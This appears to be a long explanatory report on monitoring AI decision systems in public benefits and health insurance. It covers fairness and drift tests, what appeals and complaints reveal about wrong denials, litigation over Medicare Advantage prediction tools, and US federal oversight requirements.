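*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) examines models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many people refinance, so early repayments rise even if the model still ranks borrowers equally well. Xu's method takes each month's number of early repayments as given and checks only whether the model had scored those loans as likely to be repaid early.

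Xu simulated outcomes for a model retrained every year, using each month's real loans and repayment counts but keeping the relationship between scores and repayment fixed. These simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in ranking accuracy from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The 95% intervals are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but much of the movement on a dashboard that tracks ranking accuracy can evidently occur without any change in how scores relate to repayment. If the model predicts too many or too few repayments, the lender can often correct this by adjusting the overall level of the predictions. A weaker link between scores and outcomes calls for a review of the model itself.

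### A betting test for gaps between groups

The agency may also want an alarm for a gap between groups that it can check after every decision. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed one around an imaginary sceptic who bets that the system treats two groups differently. For refusals, it works as follows:

1. The sceptic starts with wealth of 1.
2. Before each round, the sceptic chooses a stake $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, using only earlier results.
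3. The agency draws one random claimant from each group and records a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0.
4. The sceptic's wealth is multiplied by $1 + \lambda(Y_B - Y_A)$, where $Y_B$ and $Y_A$ are the two results.
5. The test signals a difference if wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, that is 20.

Refusal rates are 25% in Group B and 18.75% in Group A, for which the best fixed stake is about 0.18. Wealth then rises by 18% when the agency refuses only the claimant from Group B, falls by 18% when it refuses only the one from Group A, and otherwise stays the same. In 525 typical pairs, there would be about 107 rises and 74 falls, and

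$$1.18^{107} \times 0.82^{74} \approx 20$$

The test typically needs about 525 pairs, but the number varies a lot by chance. About one run in six would finish within 200 pairs, and about one in nine would take more than 1,000. Chugg and colleagues' method also has to learn a good stake as it runs, which can take extra pairs.

#### Why the agency can look at any time

If both groups have the same refusal rate, each bet is fair and expected wealth stays at 1, whatever stakes the sceptic chooses. Suppose the sceptic plans to stop on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, expected wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game without debt. This 5% limit, which follows from Ville's inequality, applies however long the test runs, so the agency can check the sceptic's wealth after every pair.

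Each restart of the test carries its own 5% chance of a false alarm. An agency that began a new test every quarter could have up to a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in two years.

#### Allowing for small gaps

If an agency wants to ignore gaps below some tolerance $\varepsilon$, the sceptic places two separate bets, one for each direction, and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the difference each time. The test signals if either bet reaches $2/\alpha$, or 40. With a tolerance of two percentage points, detecting the 6.25-point gap would typically take about 1,400 pairs instead of 525.

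A gap in refusals can reflect a real difference in entitlement, so the agency could instead run the test only on entitled people, among whom 2.5% in Group B and 0.97% in Group A are wrongly refused. The test would then typically need about 850 pairs. To find that many entitled people through random reviews, the agency would have to check about 2,200 claims, which would take about 1,100 hours. The method can also use samples that favour some claims, with suitable weights, but it then usually takes longer.

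#### How well it works

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance could produce. They used data on credit defaults, census incomes and health insurance. Repeating the permutation test without correcting for the repetition was occasionally faster, but only when its false-alarm rate was above about 50%. A corrected version was usually slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate, including when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. They did not compare it with other sequential tests.

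The guarantee still assumes that, if nothing has changed, the scores could equally well have come in any order. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a related betting method to monitor forecasting models that a correction program kept adjusting. On real data with no deliberate corruption, the monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the theory would allow about seven. Some of the real data may have changed, but the alarm also went off in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. When Han and Qu fed the same monitor independent random scores, it went off in at most one run in 60. The forecasting system's scores broke the assumption even without drift, but the experiment did not show which part of the system was responsible.

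Benefit claims may not arrive in random order, for example when a factory closes and hundreds of similar workers apply in one week. Before relying on any alarm, the agency should run it on old data from a stable period and count how often it goes off.

### Other ways to monitor fairness over time

#### Audits with limited access

An outside auditor may see only a system's answers to the cases they submit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested a method for this situation in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. After each answer, the method compares how well the results so far fit two explanations, that the fairness gap is within the tolerance or that it is above it. The audit stops when one explanation fits much better. If neither does after 4,000 cases, or the cases run out first, the audit ends without a verdict.

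They audited models that predict whether people earn over $50,000, comparing men and women with a tolerance of five percentage points. These are the results for one type of model on two census datasets, with 20 runs each:

| Data and measure | True gap | Average cases used | Correct verdict | No verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older data, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
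| Newer data, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Newer data, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Older data, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The method saves a lot of work when the gap is large, but is often inconclusive when the gap is close to the tolerance. Audits with a fixed sample of up to 4,000 cases were right at least 95% of the time in these four tests. In the last row, however, the fixed sample included every available case, so it was bound to match the true answer.

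Seeing the model's raw internal scores sometimes let auditors reach a result with fewer cases. The second audit in the table needed 708 cases with them, instead of 2,349. But raw scores gave no consistent advantage in audits of equal opportunity, and a gap in average scores is not the same as a gap in decisions. Unlike the betting test, this method has no exact guarantee on false alarms. A regulator that uses it should decide beforehand what happens to a company whose audit ends without a verdict.

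#### Estimates after every decision

An alarm shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of the gap and its margin of error after every decision. In the paper's examples, a bank's loans and a college's admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

The monitors offer two kinds of guarantee. A "pointwise" 95% interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment chosen in advance, which is enough for an annual report. A "uniform" 95% interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at all moments at once, so it is wider. An agency that watches the estimate and acts as soon as it looks bad needs the uniform kind. The monitors assume that the probabilities behind the decisions stay fixed, so after an update they would blend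 the old and new systems into one estimate.

#### A CUSUM for group gaps

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to monitor models after a fairness fix. The chart adds up the amount by which the gap in positive predictions between groups exceeds 0.11, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.13 would trigger it after about five or six checks.

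The test covered 21 combinations of models and data from eight evaluations, and simulated part of the original gap returning. The chart quickly flagged nine models whose gaps had never fallen below 0.1, including some that the fix had improved. It flagged five more within eight steps after the simulated change began, but all five used the same law-school data. It never flagged the other seven, although one reached a gap of almost 0.13, because the gap didn't stay that high long enough to trigger the alarm.

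Narla also describes a commercial alternative, Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which checks each scheduled period separately and alerts when the confidence interval lies outside an allowed range. In principle, a CUSUM should be better at detecting a small gap that persists, but Narla compares only the designs and did not run both tools on the same data. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies a CUSUM to fairness in clinical risk models, describes its work as only an initial probe.

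The 0.1 limit would be a poor choice for the benefits agency. The agency's gap is 0.0625 for all refusals and about 0.015 for wrong refusals of entitled people, so neither gap would set off the alarm, however long it lasted.

### When the model changes in the middle of a series

The agency knows when it updates a model, so it doesn't need a chart to detect the change. Before switching from version 4.2 to 4.3, it should run both on the same claims and review those on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 claims, and reviewers check a random 200 of these. If the new version is right on 120 and the old one on 80, the new version would make about 200 fewer mistakes across all the claims. The 95% interval for the new version's share of correct answers where the two disagree is 53–67%, so it is very probably better. The agency should also compare the versions for each group,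 since an update can help most people and harm a few.

After the switch, the agency should start a new chart but keep the old target. If it reset the target to each new version's error rate, five updates that each added half a percentage point could raise the share of wrong refusals from 5% to 7.5% without triggering an alarm. The agency should use the decision record to match each appeal or late outcome to the version that made the decision.

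The betting test can continue through an update, because Chugg and colleagues' guarantee still holds when the model changes, as long as the groups' rates stay equal. To find out whether the new version alone has a gap, the agency can start a second test on the day of the update. If each test has at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that either gives one is at most 5%.

An alarm after an update doesn't always mean the model has got worse. In Xu's mortgage study, one chart went off in January 2005, after the first retraining since the start of monitoring had strengthened the link between scores and repayment.

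#### Approving updates in advance

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines whether an auditor can approve a range of future updates at once. The owner tells the auditor what kind of model may replace the current one. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to look for replacements with the same statistical parity gap. This never requires a more complex analysis than learning the model's full behaviour, but halving the permitted error still takes roughly four times as many cases. If the range of possible models is unlimited in complexity, no sample is large enough.

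In tests on data about criminal defendants and students, the original model was a logistic regression and the replacements were neural networks or random forests. Ajarra and Basu report that the error in the estimated gap stayed below 0.5 percentage points, but their summary for 1,000 cases gives errors of 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. The method also preserves whatever gap already exists. A new benefits model could keep both groups' refusal rates unchanged and still wrongly refuse many more people.

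#### When the AI grader changes

If an AI grader supplies the monthly error counts, an update to the grader can look like a change in the benefits model. Li's solution is to have the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that have human verdicts. Because the cases and verdicts never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human verdicts must come from the grader.

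Li tested this with two real changes to a grader. When a different version of Google's Gemini model replaced the original, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When the grader received stricter instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The agency has to repeat the fixed cases often enough, or the main alarm may go off well before the grader check does.

### What to do after an alarm

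The agency should first check the data, because a broken payroll feed, missing records, a new reviewer or a change in how the agency draws the sample can raise the error count. These checks should take a day or two, and reviewers can start on a fresh random sample of refusals at the same time. They need a fresh sample because the chart flags months with unusually high counts, which tend to exaggerate the problem.

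Staff then need to find the cause. An alarm usually comes after the change that triggered it, and Farran warns that existing methods often confuse the two dates. On the CUSUM above, the alarm came in month 9, but the sum was last at zero in month 3, which suggests the problem began around month 4. Staff should look for updates, rule changes and new kinds of claimants from around that time.

Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which groups possible causes into branches. For the agency, the branches could be changes in who applies, in the recorded data, and in how the data relate to entitlement. Caseworkers, IT staff, a statistician and the vendor should work on it together, because each will know about different changes. Some alarms will reflect harmless shifts, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that these should not trigger costly intervention.

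The agency should settle its responses before the first alarm, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. It might adopt rules like these, based on a fresh sample of 400 refusals:

| Finding | Response | Who decides, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the error rate includes 5% | Keep the system running and double the monthly reviews | Head of monitoring, within 10 working days |
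| The whole interval is above 5% | Restrict the system: caseworkers decide the affected claims without its recommendation | Head of claims, within 5 working days |
| The errors began with an update, and the old version does better on the same claims | Roll back to the old version | Head of claims, within 2 working days |
| The whole interval is above 10%, or a fault is stopping the wrong people's payments | Stop using the system for refusals | Duty manager, the same day |

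If 32 of the 400 refusals were wrong, the estimate would be 8%, with an interval of about 5.3% to 10.7%, and the second rule would apply. Each decision needs a named person with the authority to make it and a deputy for holidays. Rolling back also requires an old version that still runs and follows the current benefit rules, and the agency should check that it has one before it needs it.

Stopping the whole system could leave claimants waiting months for their money, because caseworkers would have to decide every claim from scratch. Stopping only the recommendations to refuse is more manageable. The model produces about 390 of these a week, and deciding those claims without it would take caseworkers about 195 hours, roughly the work of five full-time staff.

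If the deadline passes without a decision, the restriction should take effect automatically. An automatic response is safe only if it does little harm when the alarm is false. In Han and Qu's experiment, every alarm made the correction program adapt more aggressively and partly reset it. During one difficult period, repeated alarms made the error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor. The agency should therefore never retrain the model on the basis of an alarm alone. Extra human review is a better default because a false alarm then uses staff time but doesn't change the model.

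Fixing the system doesn't correct the refusals it has already caused, so the agency should also make a named person responsible for correcting them. It should close the alarm only when a new random sample shows that the error rate has come back down. It should then restart the chart from zero with the original target.

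## What appeals, complaints and incident reports reveal about harm

Review samples and control charts count wrong decisions, but they don't show whether a family that was wrongly refused a benefit had to borrow from relatives for a month or lost its home. An agency learns that mainly from appeals, complaints, staff reports and conversations with claimants. These sources can reveal a serious problem within days, but most of them depend on the few people who choose to come forward, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

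### Errors and harms

An error is a decision that fails the agency's standard of correctness, while a harm is damage to someone's finances, health, home or other interests. If the agency rightly approves a claim after 14 weeks and three requests for the same payslip, it has made no error, but the claimant may have fallen behind with the rent. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim and a colleague corrects it before the letter goes out, the agency has made an error but caused no harm. A wrong approval can also harm the person who receives the money if the agency demands €6,000 back two years later.

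Two identical errors can also have very different effects. A wrong refusal may cost one claimant €40 a month and another their whole income. The agency therefore needs a harm scale alongside its error counts, and a simple one might look like this:

| Level | What happened to the person | Can back payment repair it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing to repair | A colleague corrects the refusal before the letter goes out |
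| 1 | Inconvenience | Yes | A payment arrives a week late |
| 2 | Hardship | Mostly | The claimant borrows money for food |
| 3 | Serious damage | Partly | The claimant skips medicine or gets an eviction notice |
| 4 | Severe damage | No | The claimant loses their home or ends up in hospital |

Reviewers should record separately how long the harm lasted and how many people it affected. The number of people should be an estimate that includes those the agency has not yet found.

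Multiplying level, weeks and people into a single score can put faults in the wrong order, because the levels are only ranks and level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2. Suppose a faulty payroll feed causes level 2 harm to 300 people for ten weeks, while a mix-up of identities causes level 4 harm over the same period to five people, who lose their homes. The payroll fault would score 6,000 and the mix-up 200, so the agency would deal with the evictions last. A safer rule is to treat any level 4 harm as urgent, and to use people and weeks only to rank faults at the same level.

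The decision record rarely contains enough information to choose a level of harm. The file for claim 048213 shows that the claimant went ten weeks without the benefit, but not whether they had savings or received an eviction notice, so someone has to ask them.

### How little appeals establish

Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 20,000 refused claimants appeal, and 400 win. These results don't show how many of the 18,000 people who didn't appeal were wrongly refused. A critic who says that 20% of refusals are wrong, because a fifth of appeals succeed, is assuming that those people were wrongly refused as often as the people who appealed. If the agency replies that the figure is 2%, because it has had to reverse only 400 of 20,000 refusals, it is assuming that none of them were.

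Without such an assumption, appeals give only a range. If $N$ is the number of refusals, $A$ the number of appeals and $W$ the number of successful ones, and the appeals office always decides correctly, then

$$\frac{W}{N} \;\le\; \text{share of refusals that are wrong} \;\le\; \frac{W + (N - A)}{N}$$

For the agency, the possible range is from 2% (400 of 20,000) to 92% (18,400 of 20,000). The true figure is 5% (1,000 of 20,000), because 600 of the people who didn't appeal were also entitled.

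The success rate is also a poor measure of change. In this example, 1,600 people appeal although the agency was right to refuse them. If clearer letters persuaded 1,000 of them not to appeal, the success rate would rise from 20% to 40% even if the agency's decisions stayed the same.

If 100 of the 400 successful claimants won because of a document the agency had never seen, and the agency counts only refusals that were wrong on the evidence it had, the lower limit falls to 1.5%. The upper limit rises if the appeals office sometimes rejects people who were entitled.

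#### Reviewing refusals that nobody appealed

The agency can close most of this gap by reviewing a random sample of the 18,000 refusals, once the deadline for appeals has passed. If reviewers check 600 of them and find 20 wrong, the estimated total is

$$400 + 18{,}000 \times \frac{20}{600} = 1{,}000$$

The 95% interval is about 740 to 1,260 people, or 3.7% to 6.3% of refusals. The 300 hours of work narrows the range from 90 percentage points to less than three. This estimate is also slightly more precise than one from reviewing 600 refusals drawn from all 20,000, which would give 3.3% to 6.7%, because the appeals office has already decided 2,000 of the cases.

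### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance has the same problem on a much larger scale. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many services, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will cover it.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers submit to the government. Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

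By the formula above, the share of denials that are wrong could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%, or from 380,000 denials to 4 million, though many people read the last figure as evidence that it is four in five. Even the lower limit is open to dispute because, as KFF points out, an insurer may overturn a denial when the original request lacked a document. The initial denial may then have been correct, but the patient still had to wait, which is a harm either way.

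Comparisons between insurers are no easier. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of appealed denials and Centene 95.5%, so Kaiser might seem to make far fewer mistakes. But only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials led to an appeal, so the share that were wrong could be anything from 0.8% to 99.2%. Denial rates can mislead too, because some insurers require authorisation much more often than others:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
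|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate is three times Elevance's, yet their members receive about the same number of denials.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, the latest year available, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The overturn rate was previously 80.7%, but the fall isn't necessarily a trend, since the new figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests. A new federal rule requires insurers to publish these percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate even a range from them.

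In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in June 2019. Expert reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's appeal figures for 2019 are consistent with a share anywhere from about 6% to 99%, so the true share was probably near the bottom of that range. If the same share had applied in 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied over 500,000 requests that year.

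### What is known about AI's part

None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from those that didn't. The best-known evidence about AI concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's services in July 2019 and bought the company in 2020.

A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The increase is a good reason to investigate, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

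#### The case against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the nH Predict model in place of doctors to end coverage early. It also alleges that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the model predicted, and disciplined those who didn't.

The complaint's most widely quoted claim is that the model has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reversed, which they plead "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but haven't yet proved it. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Even if both numbers were right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act plans,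 a different kind of insurance, and is far below the 11.5% that KFF found for Medicare Advantage. The 90% figure was still spreading online in September 2026, when *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explained where it came from.

UnitedHealth Group denies both figures in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company says that only physicians can deny care on medical grounds, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to stay.

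Using the prediction to set review dates matters even if the rest of UnitedHealth's account is right. An earlier review lets the insurer stop paying sooner, so a prediction could affect how long coverage lasts even if no physician sees it. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to take a random sample of stays and compare the predicted length, the review dates and the physician's decision with an independent judgement of what the patient needed.

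The court dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the contract claims continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's design and use, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI review board, but not the source code or data. The court has not decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

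#### The cases against Humana and Cigna

Humana faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky over nH Predict. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document for the court, Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says that physicians make each denial individually, using only Medicare's criteria. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to move for class certification and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

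The California case against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna used it to reject claims without its doctors opening the patients' files. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. In March 2025 a judge allowed some of the plaintiffs to pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Both sides have proposed that the plaintiffs file for class certification by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

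### Who doesn't appeal

People have several reasons not to appeal, although direct evidence about those who stay silent is thin.

Some patients don't know that they can appeal, or how to do it. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a vendor's summary of KFF research, cites a survey in which many people, including Medicare members, were confused about their coverage and didn't know how to file an appeal. Patients who stay in a nursing home during an appeal may also have to pay for the extra days if it fails, and McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that this risk discourages people from asking for a review. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say that many patients are too ill to appeal, which is plausible for people who have just left hospital.

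Appeal rates also vary a lot with the kind of service. KFF gives figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run version, which requires authorisation for only a few services. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. Ambulance companies may appeal more often because they have staff to do the paperwork and repeat business to protect, while a patient who needs a wheelchair may give up. We can't infer from the high success rate for equipment how many of the 98.5% of denials that weren't appealed were wrong.

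The wording of the benefits agency's refusal letter probably affects whether a claimant notices the mistake. Someone who reads only "income above limit" may assume that the agency knows the rules, whereas a letter stating that the agency counted an income of €1,720, including a payment of €310, gives the claimant a chance to catch the error.

### Grouping complaints by cause

Complaints cover problems that appeals usually miss, such as delays, repeated requests for documents and confusing letters. The agency should code each complaint by cause and link it to the decision record, so that staff can see whether complaints with the same cause come from the same model version or data feed. The total number of complaints is less informative, because a rise in complaints about one-off payments from 3 a month to 15 could easily go unnoticed among 400 others.

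A few complaints with the same cause are enough to justify a search for other people affected. After three complaints about one-off payments, staff can search the stored payroll data for every refused claimant who received such a payment, including those who never complained.

But the agency shouldn't use complaints to compare groups. Suppose that only wrongly refused people complain, and that 40% of them do so in Group A but only 20% in Group B, where fewer people trust the agency. It would receive 250 complaints from Group A (1.7% of that group's refusals) and 75 from Group B (1.5%). Group B would seem slightly better off, even though its refusals are almost twice as likely to be wrong. Press coverage can also distort comparisons over time, because more people complain after reading that others have.

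### Contacting a random sample of people

The agency can learn how much harm its decisions do by contacting a random sample of claimants a few months after the decision. The sample should include people it approved, since they may have suffered from delays. Interviewers could ask whether claimants missed rent, borrowed money or went without medicine, and ask those who were refused but didn't appeal why they didn't. An outside organisation should do the interviews and keep the answers away from fraud investigators, since claimants would otherwise have good reason not to talk.

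The main weakness is non-response, because someone who has lost their home is hard to reach at their old address. Suppose the agency tries to contact 500 refused claimants, 300 respond and 30 of those have received an eviction notice. That is 10% of respondents, but the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The remedy resembles the one for appeals. If interviewers make a special effort to find a random 40 of the 200 who didn't respond, and 8 of them have received a notice, the estimate becomes

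$$\frac{30 + 200 \times \frac{8}{40}}{500} = 14\%$$

The refusals may not have caused the eviction notices, because people who apply for benefits are often short of money already. The agency could compare wrongly refused claimants with entitled claimants of similar income whom it approved promptly. If 14% of the first group and 5% of the second received notices, the refusals probably caused much of the difference.

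### Staff reports and public incident databases

Caseworkers may notice a fault before any claimant does, for example when the screen shows someone else's income. They also see near misses, which never lead to a complaint because somebody caught the error in time. But caseworkers are less likely to report problems that reflect badly on them, such as approving the model's recommendations without opening the documents, and they can't report what they don't recognise as a problem.

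Incident reports can miss most harm. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't thought of the missed events as something to report. A rise in reports can therefore be a good sign. If an office goes from 5 reports a month to 20 after a training session, its staff have probably become better at spotting faults. An office that reports nothing for a year deserves a closer look. US aviation encourages openness by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them.

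Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect incidents from many organisations. Both rely heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic events, well-known companies and cases in which someone already knows that AI was involved. A wrongly refused benefit claim rarely has any of these features. The databases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many decisions the systems made without incident. A rise in yearly entries could reflect more harm, more AI use or more journalists covering AI.

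Organisations seldom share what they know about incidents. Rao and colleagues list this among the obstacles to monitoring, and practitioners repeatedly asked them for guidance on tracking incidents. Legal duties to report serious incidents may make more information available, though an organisation can report only the harms it has noticed.

For now, a database is most useful to the agency as a list of things to look for. For example, an entry about mistaken identities in another country's benefits system could prompt the agency to search for shared names and dates of birth before any of its own claimants complains.

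## What laws, government policies and AI suppliers require

Random reviews, control charts and interviews with claimants cost money, and an agency that skips them avoids finding bad results it would have to explain. Whether monitoring happens therefore depends partly on who requires it. The US government and Canada already require public bodies to monitor AI decisions about people, and the EU will require providers and deployers to do so from December 2027. None of the three sets a sample size or a maximum error rate.

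### The US federal memorandum

M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test their high-impact AI and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", to identify adverse impacts. This monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the data or in how staff use the system. Agencies must also mitigate the problems they find, document the system properly and, "where possible", make the evaluation traceable.

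The memorandum doesn't define "feasible" or "periodic". A US counterpart of the benefits agency could have someone review ten refusals once a year and plausibly claim to comply. If 5% of its refusals were wrong, there would be a 60% chance that the ten included none of them. The memorandum also focuses on adverse impacts on "the performance and security of AI functionality", including those that may break privacy or civil-rights law. An agency could read that as a duty to check that the software works, without finding out what happened to the people it refused.

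Other duties support the monitoring. An agency must write an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies must also train the staff who use the system and offer people an appeal where appropriate.

The memorandum's strongest provision requires an agency to safely stop using AI for a high-impact purpose if that use doesn't meet the minimum practices. But the agency judges its own compliance, and the memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant could not sue an agency for ignoring it. Agencies must be ready to show OMB that they have implemented the practices, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish what their monitoring finds.

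Agencies also have two formal ways to avoid some or all of these duties:

- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify this in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary.
- **Pilots.** A pilot of "limited scale and duration" is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

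The memorandum gives no maximum size or length for a pilot. If the benefits agency tried a new model on a tenth of its claims for a year, the model would help decide 10,000 claims, and at the usual error rates the agency would wrongly refuse 100 people.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened after its reporters contacted 28 of them:

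| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as still in progress and the independent review as unfinished |
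| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not respond and posted no updated inventory |

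Most of this comes from the agencies' own statements and forms. The Veterans Affairs entries are a good sign, but a completed "monitoring" field doesn't show whether the monitoring would catch a mistake. The five departments that gave no update may have done the work without publishing it. The silence from Homeland Security is the most troubling, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

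Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It waived the requirement for an independent review, although the department had labelled the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. An agency has little reason to seek a waiver if it can relabel a tool as not high-impact, which removes all the requirements for high-impact tools. A waiver lifts only the requirements it names and must be renewed every year.

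#### The dispute over "principal basis"

According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in the government-wide inventory for 2025 and classed 12% of them, or roughly 430, as high-impact. The previous year, about 16% fell into the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. The totals include projects that agencies had not yet deployed or had already retired, so fewer than 430 high-impact systems were influencing real decisions.

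Agencies also listed 110 uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact but that they judged not to be, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Wirtschafter considers the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, argues that AI usually informs a person, so it can be very hard to tell whether its output is a principal basis for the decision. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

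A broader test could cover a tool that only finds the right page of a manual, and staff would then spend time on assessments that protect nobody. Some of the relabelling in April therefore looks reasonable, since a general office assistant such as Copilot needn't be the basis of any decision about a person. But whether a tool is a principal basis for decisions depends on how staff use it, which agencies can measure. If caseworkers receive 60 planted files with wrong recommendations and follow the recommendation in 50, the recommendation is clearly a principal basis for their decisions, regardless of its label in the procedure manual. An agency that wants to rebut the presumption should have to produce this kind of evidence.

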